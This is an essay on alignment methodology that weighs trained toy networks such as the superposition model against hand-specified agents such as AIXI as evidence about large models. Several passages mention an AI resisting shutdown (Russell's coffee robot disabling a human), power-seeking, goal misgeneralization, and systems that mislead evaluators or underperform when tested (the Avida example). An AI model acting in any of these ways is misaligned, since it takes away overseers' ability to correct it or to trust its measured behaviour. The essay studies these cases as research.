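# Trained toy networks and hand-specified ideal agents as models for AI alignment

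## Two kinds of toy model and the dispute over them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers cannot study much of this subject directly, because the most capable systems are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, whose workings nobody fully understands, and some of the systems that worry these researchers most do not exist yet. So they often work with toy models. A toy model is a system made small and simple on purpose, which researchers study to learn about a larger system, its target. The targets here are mostly large trained neural networks, such as language models.

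Two kinds of toy model are common in alignment research, and researchers have drawn conclusions from both. One is a tiny neural network that a researcher trains on a made-up task. The other is an agent that a researcher defines with an equation and never trains. Machine learning researchers seem to have had more patience with the tiny network than with the equation, and people disagree about why.

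### A network with five features and an agent with one equation

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress five numbers into two and then reconstruct the original five. Each number stands for a feature, a property of the input such as a floppy ear in a photograph. If the features differ in importance and are always active, the network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. If the features matter equally and each is active only one time in twenty, the network learns to store all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement that nobody specified in advance. The directions partly overlap, and this overlapping storage is called superposition.

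The equation defines AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and a reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In the tic-tac-toe example from *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AIXI does not know which game it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler environments more weight, and always takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. No computer can carry out that calculation exactly, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) treats AIXI as a formal definition more than an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as a reference point, and describes it as optimal in the sense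 that no other agent collects more reward on the weighted average over all environments, though another agent may collect more in a particular one.

### What training fixes and what a definition fixes

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying some simple nonlinear step. The adjustable numbers inside it are its weights. In the five-feature network the whole calculation fits on two lines:

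h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of five features, h is the compressed list of two numbers, and x′ is the attempt to reconstruct x. W is a table of ten adjustable weights, b is a list of five adjustable biases, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Current language models are built from similar components but have a far more complex structure and vastly more weights.

Training needs a score for how wrong the network is, and this score is the loss. Elhage and colleagues took the squared difference between each feature and its restoration, multiplied it by the feature's importance Iᵢ, and added everything up:

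L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

with the sum running over the features and over the training examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss bit by bit. For each weight w, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if w rose a little, and moves w the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02. The procedure updates all the weights this way, repeatedly, until the loss stops falling. Practitioners mostly use variants such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, and the term "gradient descent" covers them all. A person chooses the network's layout, the data and the loss, but gradient descent determines the final weights. Someone who wants to know what those weights do has to examine the trained network.

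For an agent, we need to find a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. One way to get a policy is again to train it. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts its weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Although past reward shapes the policy, the policy does not necessarily pursue reward.

The other way is to define the policy outright. Suppose an agent must choose between two moves in tic-tac-toe. Move A wins 60% of the time, draws 10% and loses 30%, so its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Move B wins 50%, draws 40% and loses 10%, so its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An agent defined to maximize expected reward plays B, without any training.

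A utility function generalizes the idea. It assigns a number U(o) to every possible outcome o, and the agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility:

Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a. The choice of utility function can reverse the decision. For someone who dislikes draws enough to score them at −0.5, move A comes to 0.25 and move B to 0.2, and A is now the better move. When the agent acts many times, what counts is the total over the future. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) has a small example with a playground slide, in which resting at the bottom pays a little and climbing pays nothing. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, and forgoes whatever the slide would pay later.

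An ideal agent is one that chooses in this way, usually with unlimited computation. It is the main example of a hand-specified toy, whose behaviour follows from a definition or from weights that a person wrote. A trained toy gets its weights or policy from gradient descent. Unlike ideal agents, trained toys have training continuity, which means that the same kind of training procedure produced both the toy and its target.

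### The dispute

According to one rough account, machine learning researchers accepted small trained networks as a legitimate way to learn about large ones, but did not accept ideal agents as a way to learn about future AI systems, though alignment researchers had spent years studying such agents.

On the evidential view, training continuity makes a toy's results better evidence about the target. Gradient descent produced the pentagon, and it also produces language models, so if it produces overlapping storage in a network with ten weights and five biases, there is some reason to look for overlapping storage in a network with billions of parameters. Nobody trained AIXI, and a theorem about it leaves open whether any training run would yield something that behaves like it. On this view, machine learning researchers who were unmoved by the theorem were responding to a real gap in the evidence.

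According to the familiarity view, training continuity makes a toy easier for machine learning researchers to accept but does not make it better evidence. The superposition work included a loss function, plots of weight matrices and a notebook of code that reproduces some of the figures. These researchers see results in this form every day, but they do not routinely work with sums over all computable environments. On this view, they would have been less receptive to an equally informative toy from a less familiar tradition.

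Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The closest study is a pilot survey, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), which showed introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 researchers with papers at major machine learning conferences. They preferred material that was technical rather than philosophical, and that was written by other machine learning researchers. These preferences suggest that familiarity matters, but the researchers also asked for empirical evidence, as people who cared about evidential weight would. The survey included no toy models.

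The account is also rougher than it sounds. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves theorems about agents that always act optimally, without any reference to training, and NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, published it. Even AIXI has had admirers in machine learning. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* points out that Shane Legg studied it before he co-founded DeepMind, and that Ilya Sutskever has advocated the mathematics behind it as a way to understand how networks generalize. According to the same essay, the critics who use AIXI as a negative example come largely from agent foundations, the most theoretical wing of alignment research. The essay's author works on AIXI, admits to a possible bias, and concedes that researchers who had never heard of AIXI, or had no interest in it, would leave little record of that. A few eminent admirers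 therefore don't show that the field accepted the idea, but they do make it hard to argue that the field flatly rejected it.

Machine learning researchers have sometimes publicly rejected an ideal agent for reasons other than that nobody had trained it. In an exchange that *review of debate on instrumental convergence* dates to about 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a toy decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human, the optimal policy is to press the button. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, answered that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that objective without safeguards. Tony Zador, who had just written an article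 with LeCun on the subject, doubted that disabling the human was the best solution at all. LeCun was objecting to the objective, and Zador to the claimed optimum. LeCun came closest to complaining that nobody had trained the agent when he remarked that the argument is idle until someone has even the beginnings of a design for such a system.

People who defend ideal agents can accept the evidential standard and still claim to meet it. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation built around the study of AIXI, believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. If so, the definition of AIXI describes where training is heading, and a shared starting procedure matters less. The founders acknowledge that the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on their announcement argued that one can define a sequence of agents that converges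 to something like AIXI, but it does not follow that the systems companies actually train form such a sequence. This distinction seems right. The commenter also saw little reason to believe that those systems do converge in this way.

### Trained or hand-specified, network or agent

The superposition network and AIXI differ both in how they were made and in what researchers study about them. The network was trained by gradient descent and is studied for its internal representations, while AIXI is an agent specified by a definition and studied for its choices. A preference for one over the other could come from either difference. The two can vary separately, and toy models exist for all four combinations.

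*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler for making hand-specified networks. It translates short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The resulting network runs like any other transformer, but it was not trained by gradient descent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent could run past it to the end, as though it had learned to move right.

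| | Trained by gradient descent | Specified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | The five-feature network of Elhage and colleagues | A transformer compiled with *Tracr* |
| **Agent** | The CoinRun player in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | AIXI |

The mixed combinations help to show which difference matters. The CoinRun player shares its subject with AIXI, since both concern what an agent pursues, and its origin with the superposition network, since both were trained. If machine learning researchers simply dislike talk of agents and goals, they should have received the CoinRun player poorly even though it was trained. If they care about training, they should have received it much better than AIXI. A good reception would not tell us *why* they care about training, however, because the evidential view and the familiarity view both predict one.

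The compiled transformer is more useful there. It lacks training continuity, so under the evidential view it carries little weight as a guide to what training produces, but transformers are very familiar in machine learning. If researchers embraced it as a model of trained transformers, that would suggest they respond to resemblance in a broad sense, whether or not the model was trained. However, *Tracr* offers its transformers mainly as test cases for interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a network is computing. Because a person specified the program, researchers can check a tool's results against the right answer. They could therefore welcome such a toy for this use without drawing any conclusions from it about trained networks.

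The table slightly oversimplifies the comparison between the CoinRun player and AIXI. Both are agents, but only the CoinRun player is a network, so they differ in more than training.

### Acceptance and evidence

Researchers' acceptance of a toy model doesn't determine whether it is good evidence about its target. It is good evidence if it would have behaved differently had the target worked differently. A doctor may believe a sound drug trial because an old colleague ran it. Similarly, a machine learning researcher might accept the superposition network because it looks familiar, even though training continuity does make it more informative.

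The two views, as defined, contradict each other on whether training continuity adds any evidence, but each can be partly right. The added evidence might be real but small, and familiarity might explain the rest of the enthusiasm for trained toy networks. Or the evidence might be substantial for some questions, such as how networks store features, and close to zero for others, such as what a much more capable system would do with an off switch. Elhage and colleagues studied trained toy networks, which have this continuity, and still wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

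The two questions also call for different tests. A commenter on the pilot survey suggested showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped, to see how much of the preference was about status. The survey's organizers thought they would probably lack the resources for it. A similar experiment on toy models would measure how much familiarity affects researchers' preferences, but it would not help answer the evidential question. Progress on that question requires looking in the target for a mechanism or regularity first found in a toy. Finding it there counts as transfer, whether or not researchers liked the toy.

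## What training by gradient descent could add as evidence

Biologists and economists also study stand-ins for the systems they care about, and philosophers of science have long argued about when a result from a stand-in tells us anything about the real system. Their debate is mostly about laboratory animals, market experiments and computer simulations, but the evidential view is close to one side of it, and the best replies to that view come from the other side.

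### Made of the same stuff

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, compared laboratory experiments in economics with mathematical models of an economy. In the experiment, real people make real decisions under artificial rules, while the model only represents people with equations. Morgan argues that the experiment supports stronger inferences about real economies because "the world and experiment share the same stuff." Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, calls this position the materiality thesis and notes that Francesco Guala defended it in 2002. In Guala's terms, an experiment has a deep, material correspondence to its target, and a simulation has only an abstract, formal one.

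Morgan and Guala weren't writing about neural networks, but their ideas extend naturally to them. The five-feature network is a small example of the kind of thing we want to understand, while AIXI is a description that may or may not fit it. "Stuff" here has to mean the process that produced the system rather than physical matter, since the same computer could run the small network, the large one and a rough approximation of AIXI.

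Morgan's second argument is that only an experiment can confound its designer by producing something that existing theory cannot explain. A mathematical model can surprise the person who built it, but that person can always trace the surprise back to the assumptions. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin dealt cards with buying and selling prices to people in a classroom and let them bargain. He had taken the prices from a standard supply-and-demand model, which predicted where trading should settle. The average price was lower than predicted and the number of sales higher, and Chamberlin began to doubt that markets tend towards equilibrium at all.

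Researchers design a toy network, as they do an ideal agent, but gradient descent sets its weights. The trained network's behaviour can therefore contradict what researchers believe about training. A theorem about an ideal agent cannot do this because it doesn't involve training.

Parke doubts that surprise separates experiments from simulations as neatly as Morgan suggests. One of her examples is Avida, a simulation in which "digital organisms" copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing resources. The experimenters wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed off any that had improved. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved to detect the test environment and perform worse there. Although Avida is entirely a computer program, its programmers had left part of the outcome to mutation and selection.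 Trained toy networks can surprise us for the same reason, since part of their outcome is left to gradient descent.

### How far findings about networks have carried

Even if trained toy networks are better evidence than hand-specified ideal agents, their results might not apply to systems far larger than any the researchers studied. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, addresses this problem in a series of essays called "More Is Different for AI". Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, recalls his earlier argument that future systems will often acquire capabilities nobody designed, simply as a result of scaling. This could make small models less informative about large ones, but elsewhere in the series he argues that empirical findings generalize surprisingly far, even across such changes.

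Steinhardt's main example from machine learning is adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Researchers discovered them in 2013, a year after the image-recognition network AlexNet, which many people take as the start of modern deep learning. Developers later began to pre-train networks on large general datasets, and the larger networks became able to pick up a task from a handful of examples. Yet as far as Steinhardt knew, every neural network still had adversarial examples, and the main partial remedy, training on such inputs, was the same for all of them. He describes a similar pattern in data efficiency. From about 2016, papers reported that pre-trained networks needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more pre-training reduced the number further. The trend continued until a few examples were enough.

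He then turns to biology, which has a longer record of learning from simple systems. The phage group, who helped to found molecular biology, studied viruses that attack bacteria because they were the simplest system available. Most biologists of the time worked on more complex organisms, and some doubted that such a simple system could teach them much. The phage work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, among other things, which made genetic engineering possible. Later, Jacques Monod worked out how genes regulate one another by studying *E. coli*, and the essentials held for humans, even though a human has about 30 trillion cells and a bacterium has one.

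An obvious objection is that all life shares an ancestry and neural networks don't. Steinhardt has some sympathy with this objection, but thinks it makes the phage group's choice look safer than it was. Shared ancestry did not guarantee that the findings would carry over, since gene regulation works somewhat differently in bacteria and humans. He says that findings carry over because of some mechanism, which is often obvious only in hindsight. Someone who holds the evidential view would propose gradient descent as the mechanism for neural networks.

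A commenter on the essay raised a harder problem. The phage researchers already knew a lot about humans, so they had some idea what to look for. Aliens who studied *E. coli* to learn about intelligent beings on Earth, whom they had never met, might conclude that these beings reproduce by splitting in two. The commenter thinks AI researchers are in the aliens' position. That seems right for systems much more capable than today's, but wrong for existing language models, whose internals researchers can examine as the phage group's successors could examine human cells.

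Steinhardt picked findings that had held up, so we can't tell from his examples how many others failed. His machine learning examples also all involve trained systems. They show that facts about trained networks can survive large changes in the networks, but not that facts about hand-specified systems would have done worse, and Steinhardt doesn't claim this. He thinks AI safety needs conceptual arguments as well as experiments, and he concedes that measurements would be unreliable on an AI that was much smarter than its examiners and was trying to mislead them.

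### Relevant similarity

Wendy Parker answered the materiality thesis in 2009. She argued that an inference is justified by similarity in the respects that matter to the question, and that shared material does not by itself guarantee such similarity. Parke agrees with her and illustrates the point with a laboratory experiment that supported two quite different inferences.

In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell and left them to evolve. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate had risen a hundredfold in three of them. The explanation was that gene variants that interfere with DNA repair had spread by "hitchhiking" on beneficial mutations, which can happen because the populations reproduce asexually. The researchers inferred that the same thing might happen in wild *E. coli* and in *Salmonella*. That inference depends on the laboratory and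 wild bacteria being closely related.

The other inference concerned the fossil record. In one population, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter over the next 100, and then levelled off again. The researchers suggested that rare beneficial mutations sweeping through a population could also explain sudden bursts of change in fossils. This inference depends on a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, and hardly at all on the populations being bacteria. A good mathematical model of a population could presumably have those properties too.

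The superposition network allows a similar pair of inferences. The first is that gradient descent will find overlapping storage when features are rarely active, and here it matters that the toy was trained. The second is that overlapping storage gives a lower loss than dropping features, which is a fact about the loss function that someone could prove with pencil and paper. A machine learning researcher who is convinced of the second claim only after seeing the trained network is responding to something other than the network's evidential value. This is probably the best argument for the familiarity view, because it applies even to a toy that everyone agrees is informative.

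Whether two systems count as the same kind of thing depends on how finely we sort them. Parke points out that on a crude enough reading, nearly every experiment in biology uses the same material as its target, because all living things consist of carbon, hydrogen and a few other elements. Saying that a language model and the five-feature network were both trained by gradient descent may be similarly crude, since they differ in data, loss function, architecture and size.

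Parke concedes that when we know very little about a target, a physical sample or approximation of it is often the best place to start, which helps the evidential view. Nobody understands the human body well enough to trust a simulation of how a new combination of drugs will act in it, so researchers test on mice and then on volunteers. Our understanding of large networks is similarly poor. If nobody knows which features of training matter, it makes sense to use actual training, which includes features that a modeller would not have thought to specify. This modest form of the evidential view seems hard to deny, and it implies that training continuity should matter less as the theory of training improves.

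### The extrapolator's circle

If relevant similarity is what counts, we need a way to tell whether a toy has it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, called the difficulty of doing this the extrapolator's circle. We study a stand-in because we can't study the target properly, but to show that the stand-in is similar enough, we seem to need knowledge of the target that we don't have and that would make the stand-in unnecessary.

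One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Trott, a cognitive scientist who works on language models, reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* and objects that this rule makes extrapolation easiest when we know least, because that is when we know of the fewest differences. Someone who holds the evidential view carelessly applies the same rule if they assume that systems that share a training procedure are alike in other ways too.

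Another response, which Steel attributes to Guala, is to treat the result as a hypothesis and test it in the target. Russo's *Comparative process tracing* (2009) explains that this didn't satisfy Steel because the circle arises only when such a test isn't possible, and in those cases the response leaves the problem unsolved.

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the stand-in, and then compares the stand-in with the target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to them get more cancer, but that is a correlation, and a trial on humans would be unethical. Researchers therefore needed another way to find out whether humans respond to aflatoxins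 more like rats or like mice.

The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans, though if anything faster in mice. In the second, mice detoxify the substance very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, what remains binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation. Researchers saw the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish and concluded that rats were a better model for humans than mice, although they had not traced the whole process in a living human.

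If any difference in the hidden early stages would have to show up at a later stage that is easy to observe, a match at that later stage is evidence that the hidden stages match too.

Russo points out that we can use the method to learn whether a cause has its effect in the target, but not how, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. She also notes that doctors apply clinical trial results to new patients without comparing mechanisms. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* calls Steel's account the best analysis so far, but suggests that some extrapolations don't need it.

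Steel's method has mixed implications for toy models. In a trained toy, the data and the loss lead to weight updates, the updates lead to the final weights, and the weights produce the behaviour. A researcher can look for counterparts to each stage in a large network. An ideal agent has only the last part of that chain. It has a goal and makes choices, but it has no stage at which it acquired the goal. Comparing the later stages therefore won't help us find out whether training would produce an agent with such a goal, which favours the evidential view.

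On the other hand, Steel tells researchers to look for differences where they are most likely. Nobody doubted that the toy network and the language model were both trained by gradient descent, so confirming it rules out very little. The two are much more likely to differ in their data and scale.

### When two networks share a mechanism

To compare a mechanism across two networks, we also need criteria for deciding whether it is the same mechanism in both. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five kinds of correspondence that could hold between components of different language models. Its main examples are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones.

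- **Functional:** the components do the same job, wherever in each model they are. Trott treats this as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same.
- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or of internal activity.

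Induction heads do well by these standards. When the current token has already occurred in the text, an induction head helps the model predict whatever followed it last time. Researchers have found these heads in models of various sizes. The heads emerge in a similar way during training, work with the same kind of partner head and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Trott thinks it also helps that their job is so close to the models' training task, predicting the next token.

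Trott then tested something simpler, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He used four of the smaller sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size, he measured the heads at 16 points in training across nine versions with different random starting points. In nearly all the models, the behaviour emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the behaviour's strength. In larger models, the behaviour emerged somewhat earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' position in the network varied much more than their timing, even between models of the same size.

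So even among models with the same layout and the same training data, some facts about a mechanism carried over and others didn't. We should expect a toy with far less in common with its target to inform us about some things and mislead us about others, so "does it generalize?" is too coarse a question. Trott offers the study as a demonstration on an easy case. He measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions. He also compared only trained models with one another, so we can't tell from his results how much of the agreement came from training and how much from their shared layout.

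### How much should a result change our minds?

Probabilities make the disagreement easier to state. Every number in this example is illustrative.

Let C be a claim about the target, for instance that large language models store features in overlapping directions, and suppose we give it a probability of 0.30. A researcher then obtains a result R in a toy. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(C | R) = P(R | C) · P(C) / [P(R | C) · P(C) + P(R | not C) · P(not C)]

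Suppose the toy network would give this result with probability 0.8 if C is true and 0.4 if C is false. If the probability of C starts at 0.30, the probability that C is true and the network gives this result is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. The total probability of the result is 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.52. Seeing the result therefore raises the probability of C from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46.

If the designer set things up so that the behaviour was very likely whether or not C is true, with a probability of 0.95 if C is true and 0.90 if it is false, seeing the behaviour raises the probability of C only to 0.31. If the designer wrote the behaviour in directly, it will appear in both cases, so seeing it doesn't change the probability of C.

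| Toy result | Probability if C is true | Probability if C is false | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Nearly guaranteed by the set-up | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Written in by hand | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the result's likelihood if the hypothesis is true and its likelihood if the hypothesis is false. This ratio can be close to one even when the result is striking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, Parker similarly asks whether a simulation would have been unlikely to give its result if the hypothesis were false, and complains that modellers too often just set their output beside the data. Morgan warns that an experiment can neither confirm nor refute a theory if its rules leave participants no freedom to do anything unexpected.

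Trained toys can have this problem too. If a researcher tries one made-up task after another until the hoped-for effect appears, the resulting toy has a likelihood ratio near one. On the evidential view, training continuity increases the difference between the two likelihoods, other things being equal, while on the familiarity view it doesn't change them.

Nobody can look these likelihoods up. To defend the figure of 0.4, we'd need to know how often toys show an effect that their targets lack, which requires a record of toys whose targets someone has examined. This is the extrapolator's circle again, though a record of past cases is at least a starting point.

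A theorem about an ideal agent does not fit the table, because its conclusion follows from its assumptions whatever the target is like. It can still change the probability of a claim about the target by another route. Let A stand for the theorem's assumptions, and suppose they hold of the target with probability 0.2. Before anyone has a proof, we think C has a probability of 0.5 if the assumptions hold and 0.2 if they fail. Then:

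P(C) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26

Someone now proves that C follows from A. The 0.5 becomes 1, and nothing else moves:

P(C) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

The proof has added 0.10 to the probability of C without any training or measurement. A perfect reasoner would already have known that C follows from A, and so would gain nothing from the proof, but people are not perfect reasoners. The gain can never exceed the probability of the assumptions, so a theorem about an agent that nobody expects to build adds little evidence.

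The theorem becomes more valuable if there is reason to believe its assumptions. Suppose experiments on trained agents raised the probability of those assumptions from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability of C would then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 with the theorem and 0.38 without it. Some of the best evidence about a target might therefore come from combining a hand-specified toy with a trained one, and it would be hard to attribute that evidence to either one alone.

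### What each view predicts

If the evidential view is right, results from trained toys should hold in large trained networks more often than results from hand-specified toys do, at least on comparable questions. This advantage should shrink as the toy's data, loss and architecture differ more from the large network's. Results from hand-specified toys should hold mainly when someone has separately shown that training produces systems that meet the toys' assumptions.

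On the familiarity view, a hand-written network should be as good a guide to its target as a trained one if both resemble the target equally well in the relevant respects. The view also predicts that researchers' enthusiasm will depend on how the work looks, including its code and loss curves, and that they will be enthusiastic before anyone has checked whether its results transfer.

Counting successes would underrate ideal agents as models. Claims based on trained toy networks are mostly about the internals of networks that already exist, so researchers can check them. Many claims about ideal agents concern systems more capable than any we have, and those that nobody has been able to test shouldn't be counted as failures.

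The most useful cases are therefore those where people first argued for a claim without training anything, and a trained toy network later showed the same behaviour. If training adds evidence, we would expect the trained version to have settled something that the argument left open, such as how readily the behaviour arises or which changes to the data prevent it. If training adds only familiarity, we would expect researchers to have changed their minds when they saw the result, without learning anything new about the system being modelled.

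## Superposition in small trained networks

The idea of superposition began as a guess about large networks. Researchers who looked inside image and language models found many polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated things. One explanation was that the networks stored more features than they had neurons. But as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously shown a network doing this. It is hard to show in a large model because nobody has a list of the features the model contains, whereas in a toy model the researcher chooses the features.

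### Twenty features in five dimensions

The five-feature network from the first section is a small version of the experiment. A larger run used the same equations with 20 features and a compressed list h of five numbers. Each column Wᵢ of W is then the direction in five-dimensional space that represents feature i.

The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Feature i has importance 0.7ⁱ, so each one counts 30% less in the loss than the one before. Elhage and colleagues chose these settings to imitate real features, which they believed outnumber the neurons, differ in importance and are mostly absent from any given input.

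"Toy Models of Superposition" compares one trained version of the network without the final ReLU to several with it. The version without it keeps the five most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the other fifteen, however sparse the data are. The ReLU version does the same when the features are always active. As sparsity rises, it begins to store extra features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, starting with less important features. At higher sparsity, the most important features also share dimensions, and more complicated arrangements replace the pairs. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

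The ReLU reduces interference between features. When two features' directions are not orthogonal, activity in one changes the network's output for the other. If the directions are opposite, this interference is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors then occur only when both features are active at once, which is rare when features are sparse.

To study the arrangements, Elhage and colleagues made all the features alike, squeezed 400 of them into 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each one received:

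Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular shapes: 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were at least partly an artifact of the toy model. They expected real networks to show superposition, a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps a link between superposition and adversarial examples. They were much less sure that the geometry, or the way it formed during training, would carry over.

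### Two features in one dimension

The pencil-and-paper argument for overlapping storage is simplest when two equally important features must be stored in a single number. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is uniform on [0, 1]. Each feature therefore has an average value of p/2 and an average square of p/3.

One option is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the mean, p/2, for the second. The expected squared error is the variance of the second feature:

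p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store both in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reads back ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If at most one feature is active, both readings are exact. If both are active, the network reads the larger one as the difference between them and the smaller one as zero, so each reading is wrong by the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6. There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected cost is:

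p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

Storing both is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Chance that a feature is active | Cost of storing one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 |

At p = 0.05, storing both features costs about a nineteenth as much as storing one.

This compares only two candidates, and there could be better ones. For instance, a small positive bias improves the opposite-direction solution, so the real boundary between the two is somewhat above 4/7. In a comment published with the original work, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found another solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When features are often active and both matter, the best weights can be roughly equal, at about 1/√2 each, so the network stores a blend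 of the two features and outputs their average for both. With equal importance, the loss of this solution is also p/3 − p²/4, so it is lower than that of the opposite-direction solution when p is above the same 4/7.

The threshold also depends on the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through a similar example in which each feature is either on or off. Storing both features in opposite directions beats storing one and reading the other as zero when p is below 1/2. If the network may guess the mean for the dropped feature, as above, the threshold falls to 1/3. The survey also shows that, as the features in this example become rarer, a ReLU reading recovers almost all of each feature's variance, while the best linear reading never recovers more than half.

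Each of these calculations starts with a quantity to minimize and compares ways of minimizing it. The prediction is that a good enough optimizer will reach the solution with the lowest value. People reason about ideal agents in the same way. Gradient descent plays no part in the calculations, so the conclusion that sparse features should share dimensions follows from an argument about optimality. The training results show that gradient descent can find the predicted solution.

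### What the training runs added

Elhage and colleagues checked the argument against trained networks. For two features in one dimension, they varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then computed exact losses for three solutions (keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions) and mapped which had the lowest loss. Both the map from trained networks and the calculated map show abrupt changes from one way of storing the features to another.

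The trained map was blurry around the point where the three regions meet because, as McGrath's exact solution shows, the best weights there shift smoothly from one arrangement towards another. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two separate minima. Near a boundary, the better minimum can attract gradient descent from a considerably smaller range of starting points than the worse one, so training may well settle on the worse solution, which the optimality argument doesn't predict.

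Elhage and colleagues partly avoided the problem by choosing among runs. To get clean results for the pentagon, they had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. For a variant with ten features, five neurons and a second ReLU, they trained a thousand networks at each setting and displayed the best. Choosing the best run is a reasonable way to find out what the optimum looks like, but it removes many of the imperfections of training, which makes the trained toy more like an ideal agent. Developers don't select large language models from a thousand copies in this way. In the ten-feature case, at least, typical runs often resembled the best, so the selection is less of a concern there.

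Other results could only have come from training networks or from a theory of training. In networks with many features, individual features jump from one fraction of a dimension to another during training, and the loss drops suddenly as they do. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough room to give every feature its own dimension. Some neurons still became polysemantic, because the random starting weights had placed several features near the same neuron and the training method then kept them there. I count this as better support for the evidential view than the pentagon, because training produced something that an optimality argument gives no reason to expect.

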